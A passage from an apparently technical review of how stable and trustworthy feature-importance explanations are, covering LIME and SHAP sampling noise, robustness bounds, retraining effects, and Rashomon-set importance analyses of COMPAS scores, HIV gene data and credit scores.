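Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the probability of default once income is at least \$10,000 below this applicant's, and income has no other effect. If the weighted copies follow a normal distribution around the applicant with a standard deviation of \$2,500, almost none reach the threshold, and LIME's line adds only 0.0001 for each \$10,000 drop in income. With a standard deviation of \$10,000, the line adds 0.048, and with \$30,000, it adds 0.025. Each line is the best fit to its own neighbourhood with unlimited copies, so the differences are not due to chance.

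A narrow kernel also makes scores change faster from one applicant to the next. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on that rate for a variant called C-LIME, assuming the model's gradient is bounded. Halving the standard deviation of the sampled points doubles the limit.

### Sampled orderings and a background

SHAP values are Shapley values for a single prediction. To leave a variable out, the analyst replaces its value with values from other people's records, called the background data, and averages the model's predictions. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's income and debts, and the average prediction is 0.20 with both replaced, 0.24 with only the real income restored, 0.30 with only the real debts restored, and 0.31 with both restored. Income adds 0.04 if restored first and 0.01 if restored second,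 so its Shapley value is the average, 0.025. Debts add 0.10 if restored first and 0.07 if restored second, so their Shapley value is 0.085. The two values sum to 0.11, the difference between the average prediction and this applicant's.

With 12 variables there are 4,096 subsets to restore and 479 million orderings, so analysts usually sample. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions. For a subset of $s$ out of $d$ variables the weight is

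$$\frac{d-1}{\binom ds\,s\,(d-s)}$$

If the regression includes every subset of the variables, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With 12 variables, a subset of one has 252 times the weight of a subset of six. Lundberg and Lee define the distribution of the absent variables as conditional on the known values, but their practical method assumes the variables are independent and draws the absent values from the background data regardless of the known ones.

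Four settings can therefore move a score while the model stays the same:

- Random seed: which copies, subsets or background rows the explainer draws.
- Sample size: how many of them it draws.
- Kernel width, in LIME: how large a neighbourhood the line has to fit.
- Background data, in SHAP: whom the explainer compares the applicant with.

A large enough sample makes the choice of seed irrelevant, but kernel width and background data still matter because they change the quantity the explainer estimates.

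### How many orderings are enough?

Suppose two variables have true Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.08, and the contribution from one sampled ordering has a standard deviation of 0.2. After $m$ independent orderings for each variable, the estimated gap has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/m}$. To rank the two correctly with 97.5 per cent probability, the true gap must be 1.96 standard errors:

$$m=2\left(\frac{1.96\times0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 770$$

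With 100 orderings each, about one run in four would rank the two features incorrectly. Halving the gap to 0.01 raises the number of orderings needed to about 3,070 each.

In practice, analysts usually use each ordering to estimate every variable's contribution, so the estimates are not independent. If the two contributions always add up to the same total, as those of income and debts do in the example above, overestimating one means underestimating the other, and the analyst needs about 1,540 orderings.

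### The local Lipschitz estimate

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". By 2019, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) could cite an experiment in which repeated runs of LIME coloured different regions of the same image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had by then proposed a measure of how fast an explanation $\Phi$ changes around a case $x$:

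$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\rVert}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

Max-sensitivity is similar but does not divide by the distance moved. For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only LIME and SHAP. They fitted random forests to standard public data sets and searched within a distance of 0.1 of each test case, computing up to 40 explanations per search. In the Boston house-price data they found nearly identical cases with considerably different explanations. In a separate comparison of LIME with gradient methods, on a neural network that classified handwritten digits, small changes to the image affected LIME most. They concluded that most explanation methods are not robust, and that methods like LIME, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, are more prone to instability than gradient methods.

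The results for tabular data are hard to interpret for two reasons. A forest's predictions change in jumps, so a faithful explanation may have to jump too. And unless the explainer uses the same seed for both cases, the numerator of the estimate includes noise from rerunning the explainer. If that noise makes the explanations of two cases 0.01 apart differ by 0.05, the estimate is 5 even if the true explanation is constant, and a search for the maximum will tend to select such pairs.

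### Measuring the noise first

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) avoids that problem by measuring how much the scores change when only the seed changes. The model was a random forest that uses 12 variables from US census data to predict whether a person earns over \$50,000. Patel repeatedly explained the predictions for 120 people, using 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows for Kernel SHAP and 5,000 altered copies for LIME. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, in six versions, without refitting the forest.

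The change in Kernel SHAP's score for age exceeded the rerun noise in all six versions, by a median factor of 2.4 to 59. The change in LIME's score exceeded the noise in only two, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats, so a change had to be larger to exceed the noise. For Kernel SHAP, Patel proves that the banding is equivalent to explaining the original forest for a person of the banded age, with a banded background. Its scores moved because the forest received a different age, which is not a flaw in the explainer. The rankings hardly changed, with a median Spearman correlation above 0.97 and, typically, the same top three variables.

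In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, rerunning the explainer did change the ranking. For one confident refusal of credit, the top three variables were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another run on the same model. With 100 background rows per run, on the two larger data sets (about 45,000 rows each), changing the explainer's seed generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model. On the two smaller ones (fewer than 1,000 rows each), retraining generally caused more, probably because small samples constrain the model less.

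Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn repeated runs into a rule for how much of a ranking to report. They ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four data sets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phone prices and customer churn. For each pair of variables they compared the two distributions of scores, $p$ and $q$:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

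This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ variables has distributions at least 0.9 apart. For normal distributions with equal spread, 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.67 standard deviations between the means, so one run orders the pair correctly about 97 per cent of the time. In the example with values of 0.10 and 0.08, reaching that gap takes about 710 orderings.

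On random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every churn and diabetes case, 96 per cent of the phone cases and 74 per cent of the heart cases. For churn and diabetes, SHAP gave practically the same scores on every run.

### Why another benchmark favours LIME

In a larger comparison, LIME looks more stable than SHAP. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one variable at a time with its mean, on 32 data sets and three kinds of model in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). They slightly perturbed each case and measured the average change in the explanation. The table shows the means for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 90 to 95 per cent, and includes only cases that all the models classified correctly.

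| Explainer | Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Faithfulness estimate (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| Feature ablation | 0.64 | 0.82 |

LIME is the most stable of the three and the least faithful, and both results may come from its settings. With a kernel width of 0.1, most of the 200 sampled points probably had almost no weight, and the regression penalty would then have pulled every coefficient towards zero. Kernel SHAP also had only 200 samples, for data sets that averaged 93 variables, so rerunning it on the unperturbed case would probably have changed its scores a good deal. Conti and colleagues changed only the seed, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Feature ablation's high faithfulness is partly circular because, as Pereira and colleagues note, the metric also replaces variables.

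The maximum sensitivity figures also need care. In the highest accuracy band, LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is 0.34, which is lower than its mean average sensitivity of 0.37. A maximum cannot be lower than the average of the same numbers, so the two measures must come from different random draws.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a single scale for the stability of explanations under several kinds of perturbation. Their Explanation Reliability Index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where the drift $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations before and after a change. The change can be input noise, a duplicated variable, a model update or the next time step. Under input noise, a version of SHAP for neural networks had a drift of 0.95 on brain recordings (an index of 0.51), 0.76 on activity recognition (0.57) and 0.98 on Norwegian electricity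 load (0.51).

Some of Sengupta and colleagues' other figures are hard to accept. SHAP's drift after model updates is −0.29 on the activity data, but drift is a distance and cannot be negative. Random scores drift less over time than SHAP's on all three data sets. Their preferred method, MCIR, has a drift of exactly zero by construction, and a constant explanation also gets a perfect index.

They describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Yet in one of their comparisons, the method with the lowest index over time, gradient × input (0.21), picked the most useful variables. These variables explained 87 per cent of the outcome's variance in a simple model, while those picked by the constant explanation explained none.

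### A precise answer with the wrong background

The usual remedy for rerun noise is to average many runs, but averaging can make a badly chosen background look trustworthy, as a linear model shows. If the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula for variable $j$'s contribution is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, where $w_j$ is its coefficient and $E[x_j]$ its background average. Suppose each extra \$1,000 of income lowers the predicted probability of default by 0.004, and the applicant earns \$40,000. The applicant's income contributes −0.02 if the background is all customers, who average \$35,000, and +0.04 if it is approved customers, who average \$50,000.

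If each run draws 100 approved customers whose incomes have a standard deviation of \$20,000, the contribution has a standard error of 0.008. Averaging 50 runs reduces this to about 0.001. But for someone who wanted a comparison with all customers, the average of 0.04 is still off by 0.06, a bias that more runs would not reduce.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found a similar problem with K-Means backgrounds, which replace the data with a few weighted cluster centres. These reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Cluster centres can also describe people who could not exist. Patel avoided them because averaging the numerical codes for occupations would have produced a code that matched no occupation. An analyst can test this source of error only by deliberately changing the background, after deciding which comparison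 the applicant or auditor needs.

### Explanations after retraining

A change in the explanation after retraining matters most to an applicant who has acted on the old one. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023) gives the example of a person who raises their salary because a bank named it as the main reason for refusing them. The bank then updates its model, and the new model relies mainly on credit score.

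They analyse gradient explanations in two stages. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters before and after further training on shifted data, and let $d(D_1,D_2)$ be the total distance between the rows of the two data sets when matched as closely as possible. Then

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

where $L$ limits how fast the model's output changes with its inputs, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay and $C$ is a small constant. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term, and quadrupling the shift doubles it. This stage assumes a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and training that always finds a unique minimum.

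In the second stage, the average change in the gradient is at most a constant times the change in the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a smooth activation function, the constant grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. Meyer and colleagues use the bounds to predict which training choices help, not how large a change will be.

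The predictions held in networks with five layers, which the second bound does not cover. One experiment classified countries' life expectancy, first with data from before 2012 and then with later years added. When the networks were retrained from scratch, the gradient changed by an average of 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay set to 0.001, and 0.003 with it set to 0.01. Part of that fall may only reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay shrinks the weights. But on loan data, stronger weight decay also kept more of the top five variables the same after retraining. In the life expectancy experiment, replacing the ReLU with a gently curved softplus reduced the average change from 0.150 to 0.076.

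The next table shows how often the top three variables and their signs all stayed the same after retraining with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001. For the loan and income data, the shift was random noise added to the training inputs.

| Explainer | Life expectancy (18 variables) | Loans (23 variables) | Income (6 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
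| LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

On the loan data, Meyer and colleagues found that with LIME and Kernel SHAP, an average of nearly two of the top three variables stayed in the top three after retraining, but all three stayed less than a fifth of the time. The figures for these two methods probably reflect random variation from rerunning the explainer as well as the effect of retraining. The results on the income data look much more stable, partly because six variables allow only 20 different top-three sets, compared with 1,771 for 23 variables. SmoothGrad's figures are probably high because of averaging, which also makes its scores less specific to one applicant.

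Meyer and colleagues advise continuing to train the old model instead of starting again, and using as much weight decay as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. They started each retrained network from the same random weights as the original, so a bank that also changes the random seed should expect less agreement between the explanations before and after retraining.

### What the guarantees assume

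Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits for methods that remove variables, including SHAP. Their result for a changed model is easy to derive. Suppose two models' predictions never differ by more than $\delta$ on any input. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, so it can change by at most $2\delta$. With $d$ variables, the whole list of scores $\phi$ then moves by at most

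$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,\delta$$

For 12 variables and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.069. Each score can move by 0.02, so scores of 0.10 and 0.08 could switch order. Equal accuracy does not ensure a small $\delta$, because two equally accurate models can disagree about many individual cases.

When SHAP fills in variables independently, it creates combinations that never occur in real data, as shuffling does, and "any input" includes these combinations. Two models can therefore agree on every real customer and still have very different SHAP values. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers exploited this to hide a model's reliance on sensitive variables. If the explainer fills in absent variables conditionally on the known ones, the models need to agree only on realistic inputs to have similar SHAP values.

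The guarantee for a changed case assumes that the model is Lipschitz with a constant $L$, meaning that moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes the output by more than $Lr$. SHAP scores then move by at most $2\sqrt d\,Lr$ if the explainer fills in variables independently. The Lipschitz assumption excludes random forests, because their predictions jump. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) requires the Lipschitz limit to hold only with a stated probability for nearby cases, so it guarantees the stability of SHAP only with some probability.

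Conditional filling protects explanations better against a changed model, but it weakens the limit for a changed case by replacing $L$ with $L+2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest possible prediction, and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the absent variables changes with the known ones. For two standardised normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M=1.54$, so $L$ becomes $L+3.1$ for a model that predicts probabilities. At a correlation of 0.99, it becomes $L+10$.

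All of these limits are for exactly computed scores, so sampling noise adds further variation, although Lin and colleagues extend their analysis to sampled background data. They also call the limits conservative, because $L$ must be large enough for the steepest part of the model even if no applicant is near it.

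## Race and sex in the COMPAS risk score: importance across all good models

Retraining a model gives a bank one alternative, but thousands of others might predict just as well and rely on different variables. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) found a way to calculate the most and the least that any of these models could rely on a given variable. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, they applied it to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. American judges increasingly use such scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

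The developer, Northpointe (now part of Equivant), keeps the COMPAS formula secret, so outsiders can't shuffle race in the records and rerun the program. The program does not use race explicitly, but it could use proxies, which are variables correlated with race. Journalists published the scores it gave to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fisher and colleagues fitted their own models to these scores and asked how much a model that predicts them well could rely on race and sex.

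### Model reliance and the Rashomon set

Let $X_1$ be the variable of interest, or a group of variables, and $X_2$ all the others. Pick two people at random, $a$ and $b$, and give $b$'s record the value of $X_1$ from $a$'s. The average loss of model $f$ on such altered records is

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f)=E\,L\big(f;\,Y_b,\,X_{1a},\,X_{2b}\big)$$

Model reliance is the switched loss divided by the ordinary loss, $MR(f)=e_{\text{switch}}(f)/e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. A reliance of 1 means switching the variable leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means switching doubles it. Subtracting the ordinary loss instead of dividing by it gives permutation importance, which is related to Sobol' indices in the way found with the Ishigami function. To estimate the switched loss, Fisher and colleagues average over every pair of different observations, which removes the noise of a single random shuffle.

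The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ e_{\text{orig}}(f)\le e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\}$$

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range of $MR(f)$ over this set. If the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the variable. If the bottom is well above 1, every good model relies on it heavily.

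The set usually contains infinitely many models, so nobody can check them one by one. For the bottom of the range, Fisher and colleagues choose a number $\gamma\ge0$ and find the smallest value $h$ that $e_{\text{switch}}+\gamma\,e_{\text{orig}}$ takes anywhere in the class. Every model then satisfies $e_{\text{switch}}\ge h-\gamma\,e_{\text{orig}}$. Dividing by $e_{\text{orig}}$, which for a good model is at most some limit $e_{\max}$, gives

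$$MR(f)\ \ge\ \frac{h}{e_{\max}}-\gamma$$

They then search for the $\gamma$ that gives the highest lower bound on the range, and use a similar calculation to bound the top. Each step is an ordinary minimisation for linear models and kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to stored examples. For neural networks this is still an open problem, because nobody can guarantee finding the smallest value.

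### Two identical variables

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the same standard normal variable recorded twice, and $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise with variance 1. Every model of the form $bX_1+(1-b)X_2$ makes the same predictions, so all of them have a loss of 1. Now replace $X_1$ with an independent value $X_1'$. The error becomes the noise plus $b(X_1-X_1')$, and since $X_1-X_1'$ has variance 2,

$$MR=1+2b^2$$

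As $b$ goes from 0 to 1, reliance on $X_1$ rises from 1 to 3. An analyst could therefore report that $X_1$ is useless or that losing it triples the error, depending on whether they fitted the model with $b=0$ or $b=1$.

$b$ can also be greater than 1. For example, the model $2X_1-X_2$ also has a loss of 1, but its reliance on $X_1$ is 9. The range has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the size of the coefficients, so the top of a range can depend as much on the class of models as on the data.

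### What Fisher and colleagues found

The Broward County analysis covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, and the outcome was their COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Fisher and colleagues labelled as "admissible" a defendant's age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, and as "inadmissible" race and sex. They used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel models and fit the reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 10 per cent of the cross-validated squared error, the error on data held back from fitting.

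| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after refitting without the variables, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

For any model within the tolerance, shuffling race and sex together raises the loss by at most 56 per cent, while shuffling age, record and charge raises it by at least 77 per cent. Every good model in the class therefore relies more on these three admissible variables than on race and sex. Sampling error makes this comparison less secure, since the two bootstrap intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73. No model in the class, good or bad, can have a reliance above 3.61 on the admissible variables, because the class limits how sharply predictions can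 vary, so COMPAS itself could rely on them more.

These ranges describe Fisher and colleagues' own models. To extend them to COMPAS, they assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. If so, a COMPAS reliance above 1.73 would produce intervals as low as theirs less than 5 per cent of the time. (For the admissible variables they give the corresponding limit as 1.77, but the end of the confidence interval is 1.62.)

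Taken literally, the assumption involves an undefined ratio, because COMPAS reproduces its own scores exactly and its ordinary loss is therefore zero. The assumption makes more sense when applied to the best possible prediction of the score from the five measured variables, which still has some error.

Fisher and colleagues tested this kind of assumption by fitting straight-line models to simulated data in which the true relationship was curved. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance at least 95 per cent of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals did so less often. However, their intervals were two to four times as wide as the bootstrap ones. With stronger curvature both methods failed, mostly because no good straight-line model relied on the variable to the right degree. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed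 around a wrong value.

The low figure for race also depends on treating prior offences as admissible. Arrest rates differ between groups, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences, so a criminal record can partly act as a proxy for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. A model that used only prior offences would have a reliance on race of exactly 1, even if it gave Black defendants much higher scores on average.

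In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) collected short sets of if-then rules that predict reoffending in the COMPAS data. They checked each set for statistical parity, which holds when two groups receive a given prediction equally often. Accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, and parity by race and by gender varied widely. Two of the rule sets had similar accuracy but very different parity by race, so a court could make its predictions considerably more equal across races with little loss of accuracy.

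### Shuffled records that could not exist

In the example with identical variables, switching $X_1$ creates rows in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, which never happens in the data. The models differ only on these rows, so the whole range from 1 to 3 describes behaviour that no user would ever see. The problem is milder in the COMPAS analysis because Fisher and colleagues switch race and sex together, and any race and sex can occur with any age, record and charge, though some combinations are rarer than others.

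Their remedy is conditional reliance, which switches $X_1$ only between observations with the same $X_2$. It measures how much a model relies on information found only in $X_1$. In their example, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, which are correlated, and an analyst may want to know what wealth adds once age is known.

When the variables are identical, conditional reliance is 1 for every $b$, including the model that uses only $X_1$. This is correct for someone deciding whether to collect $X_1$, but it could mislead an auditor. A formula based on race alone would have a conditional reliance of 1 if another recorded variable, such as a detailed address, determined race exactly.

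Conditional reliance is also harder to estimate, because few people match exactly on several continuous variables. One solution is to predict $X_1$ from $X_2$ and switch only the prediction errors, which assumes the errors have the same distribution for every value of $X_2$. If the two variables have a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the errors have a variance of 0.19. The model that uses only $X_1$ has a conditional reliance of $1+2\times0.19=1.38$, compared with an ordinary reliance of 3.

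### The set of good models changes with the data

The range of a variable's importance across all good models doesn't depend on which model the analyst fit, but it still depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap resamples from an artificial data set of 124 rows and found all the good small decision trees for each. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. This is probably because the tolerance is measured from the best tree, so when one tree happens to fit a resample unusually well, few others fall within it.

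The ranges of importance were just as unstable. Donnelly and colleagues measured importance by subtraction, so zero means no reliance. For one variable, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range implies that some good trees do not rely on the variable, while the second implies that they all do.

Their solution, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, combines the two sources of variation:

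1. Draw a bootstrap resample of the data.
2. Find every tree in the class whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best tree's loss on that resample.
3. Compute the variable's importance in each of these trees.
4. Record the share of trees in which the importance is at most $k$, for every value of $k$.
5. Repeat for $B$ resamples and average the shares.

In symbols, with $\mathcal R_b$ for the good trees in resample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ for the importance of variable $j$ in tree $f$, measured on that resample,

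$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R_b|}$$

Each resample counts equally, however many good trees it yields. Suppose a variable matters in 9 of 10 good trees in one resample and in 2,000 of 10,000 in another. The method averages 0.9 and 0.2 to get 0.55, whereas pooling all the trees would give 0.20.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, where they knew which variables mattered. For each problem, they drew 50 independent data sets and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between pairs of the resulting intervals. On the problems with noise, the median overlap was 0.69 for the new method and below 0.55 for model class reliance. The new method's intervals also contained about 95 per cent of the importance values that the true rule produced on fresh data.

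### A gene not previously linked to HIV

Donnelly and colleagues then used the method to look for genes that predict how much HIV genetic material an infected cell produces. Their data covered 74,031 cells from two donors. They compared the 7,307 cells with the highest levels, about a tenth of the total, to an equal number of other cells, and kept the 100 variables that individually best separated the two groups.

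The gene LINC00486 ranked first. Its importance was above zero in 78.4 per cent of good trees, averaged over 738 resamples. Donnelly and colleagues found no earlier work connecting it with HIV, but it can activate NF-κB, which regulates the virus. The list also included PDE4D, HNRNPA2B1 and MALAT1, which other researchers had already connected with HIV, so the method can find real associations.

Model class reliance gives a different impression of LINC00486, since its range included zero in 96.2 per cent of resamples. The two figures are compatible because the range reaches zero if even one good tree does without the gene. Together they suggest that the gene is usually useful but rarely necessary. Donnelly and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing their result as strong evidence that good models need the gene.

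The 78.4 per cent is a share of trees, not the probability that the gene affects the virus. It depends on how many slightly different trees the class contains, many of which can make identical predictions. The resampling also drew cells from the same two donors each time, so it doesn't measure how the ranking would change with other donors. Donnelly and colleagues chose 738 resamples to bring the estimated share within 0.05 of its limit with 95 per cent confidence, but that limit is the share they would get by resampling the same data endlessly.

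### Faster searches and averaged predictions

Finding the good trees took about 52 minutes per resample on the HIV data, or nearly four weeks for all 738 on a single machine, although Donnelly and colleagues ran many in parallel. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presented SORTD, which is up to 100 times as fast as the earlier program, TreeFARMS. Even with ten yes-or-no variables and four levels of splits, there can be more than a trillion good trees, so listing them all is often impractical. SORTD produces the trees from lowest loss to highest and can stop at any point.

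It does this by keeping a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the two best subtrees on the left contribute losses of 0.10 and 0.40, and those on the right contribute 0.10 and 0.32, the best whole tree has a loss of 0.20. The next candidates have losses of 0.42 and 0.50. The program computes later combinations only as needed.

Arslan and colleagues used this to test how many trees an importance ranking needs. They resampled 29 data sets 20 times each and measured each variable's importance by leaving it out and searching again. They then compared rankings based on the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000.

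| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets with a top-5 Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Data sets with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

A hundred trees were usually enough to identify the leading variables, but the full order of the variables still differed noticeably on 12 of the 29 data sets. The best tree alone predicted the full order poorly.

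Averaging the predictions of all the good models might also make the predictions themselves more stable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) tested this mainly on programs that assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives, and compared it with subbagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples. Subbagging could greatly improve unstable classifiers, but it made some stable ones less stable because using a limited number of subsamples adds noise.

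Averaging good models also helped some unstable classifiers, but only when those models disagreed enough. With two identical variables, for example, all the good models make the same predictions, so averaging them changes nothing, even though their reliance on $X_1$ ranges from 1 to 3. Edelhertz and colleagues do not yet consider averaging a general substitute for subbagging.

### Variables that nobody recorded

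The Broward County data contain only five of the variables that might explain a COMPAS score. A range of importance values calculated across models that use those five may not include the importance that race or age would have if the other variables were known. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by enlarging the set of good models.

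Suppose a lender's data omit income, and the rule linking the recorded variables to default differs between high and low earners. The analyst can't see either rule, but if each would have an error rate of at most 32 per cent when applied to everyone, both belong to the set of models with error rates up to that limit. The range of a variable's importance across that set therefore includes its importance under each rule. The method, UNIVERSE, widens the range to allow for sampling error and for differences between each income group and the whole population.

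To test the method on data where the true importance was known, Donnelly and colleagues split each of four real data sets, including COMPAS records for 6,907 people, into two halves. They replaced the outcomes in each half with the predictions of a different decision tree, then hid which half each row came from. On all four data sets, the intervals contained the true importance at least 80 per cent of the time, as intended. However, they gave the method the true limit on the error rate and the true difference between the groups, both of which an analyst would have to guess.

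They also applied UNIVERSE to the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy to assess credit applications. The best tree had an error rate of 29 per cent, and every nearly optimal tree relied on the score. Once they allowed error rates up to 32 per cent, the range of the score's importance reached zero. They conclude that other variables could easily replace the score, but the calculation shows only that this is consistent with the data. Confirming it would require finding such variables and testing them.

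### How close to the best is good enough?

Every result in this section depends on the tolerance. A variant of the earlier example shows how much it can matter. In this variant, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $Y$ is still $X_1$ plus noise with variance 1. The model $bX_1+(1-b)X_2$ has a loss of $1+0.2(1-b)^2$, so models that use more of $X_2$ predict slightly worse. The table covers models with $b$ between 0 and 1. Their highest reliance on $X_1$ is 3 at every tolerance.

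| Tolerance, as a share of the best loss | Smallest $b$ in the set | Lowest reliance on $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.78 | 2.23 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.00 |

With a tolerance of 10 per cent, every good model relies on $X_1$, while with 20 per cent one of them ignores it.

Researchers have set the tolerance in several ways. Fisher and colleagues used a percentage of the loss, and Ciaperoni and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on the loss. In the HIV study and the simulations before it, the tolerance ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 depending on the data set. Raising or lowering the tolerance by a quarter in the simulations changed the share of true values inside the intervals by less than two percentage points. That is reassuring, but a quarter is small compared with the tenfold range across data sets. Arslan and colleagues avoid a tolerance by fixing the number of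 trees, but the hundredth-best tree may be almost as good as the best in one data set and much worse in another.

Sampling error gives a rough scale for the tolerance if the aim is to include every model that is statistically indistinguishable from the best. If two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of $n$ cases, exactly one is right on each of those cases, so the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$. This is 2.8 percentage points for 124 rows and 0.3 for the 14,614 cells in the HIV study, where the tolerance was 7.5 points. If the cells were independent, many of the "good" trees in that study were therefore probably worse than the best one by more than chance would explain. But the cells came from only two donors, so they probably were not independent, which is a reason for a wider tolerance.

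A wider tolerance can also be appropriate when analysts want to know which other models a bank or court could use. An institution might accept a few more errors to avoid using a sensitive variable, and the number it would accept does not depend on sampling error. Analysts can avoid relying on one tolerance by plotting the range of importance across many, as Fisher and colleagues did for COMPAS. The plot shows how much accuracy would have to be given up before a claim about importance fails. For the External Risk Estimate, that was three percentage points.

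## Variable importance in two biomedical studies: confidence intervals and repeated reanalysis

The range of a variable's importance across all good models depends on the tolerance that defines "good". Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, avoid this tolerance by defining importance as the accuracy the best possible model would lose if it could not use the variable. This is a single number that describes a population, so an analyst can put a confidence interval around it. They applied the method to HIV's resistance to an antibody. In a study of genes behind thickened heart muscle, researchers instead repeated their analysis with altered data and settings, kept the findings that recurred, and tested some of them in living cells.

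### The best model with and without a variable

Let $V(f,P)$ measure how well a prediction rule $f$ performs in a population $P$. It could be accuracy, $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that the rule explains), or AUC, the probability that the rule scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Write $f_0$ for the best possible rule and $f_{0,s}$ for the best rule that ignores variable $s$. The importance of $s$ is

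$$\psi_s=V(f_0,P)-V(f_{0,s},P)$$

This cannot be negative, because $f_0$ is the best of all the rules, including those that ignore the variable. For $R^2$, it equals the variable's total Sobol' index in $f_0$ multiplied by the $R^2$ of $f_0$. For example, if $R^2$ falls from 0.40 to 0.35 without the variable, the importance is 0.05 and the total index is 0.125. Permutation importance, by contrast, describes one fitted model, which may make little use of a useful variable.

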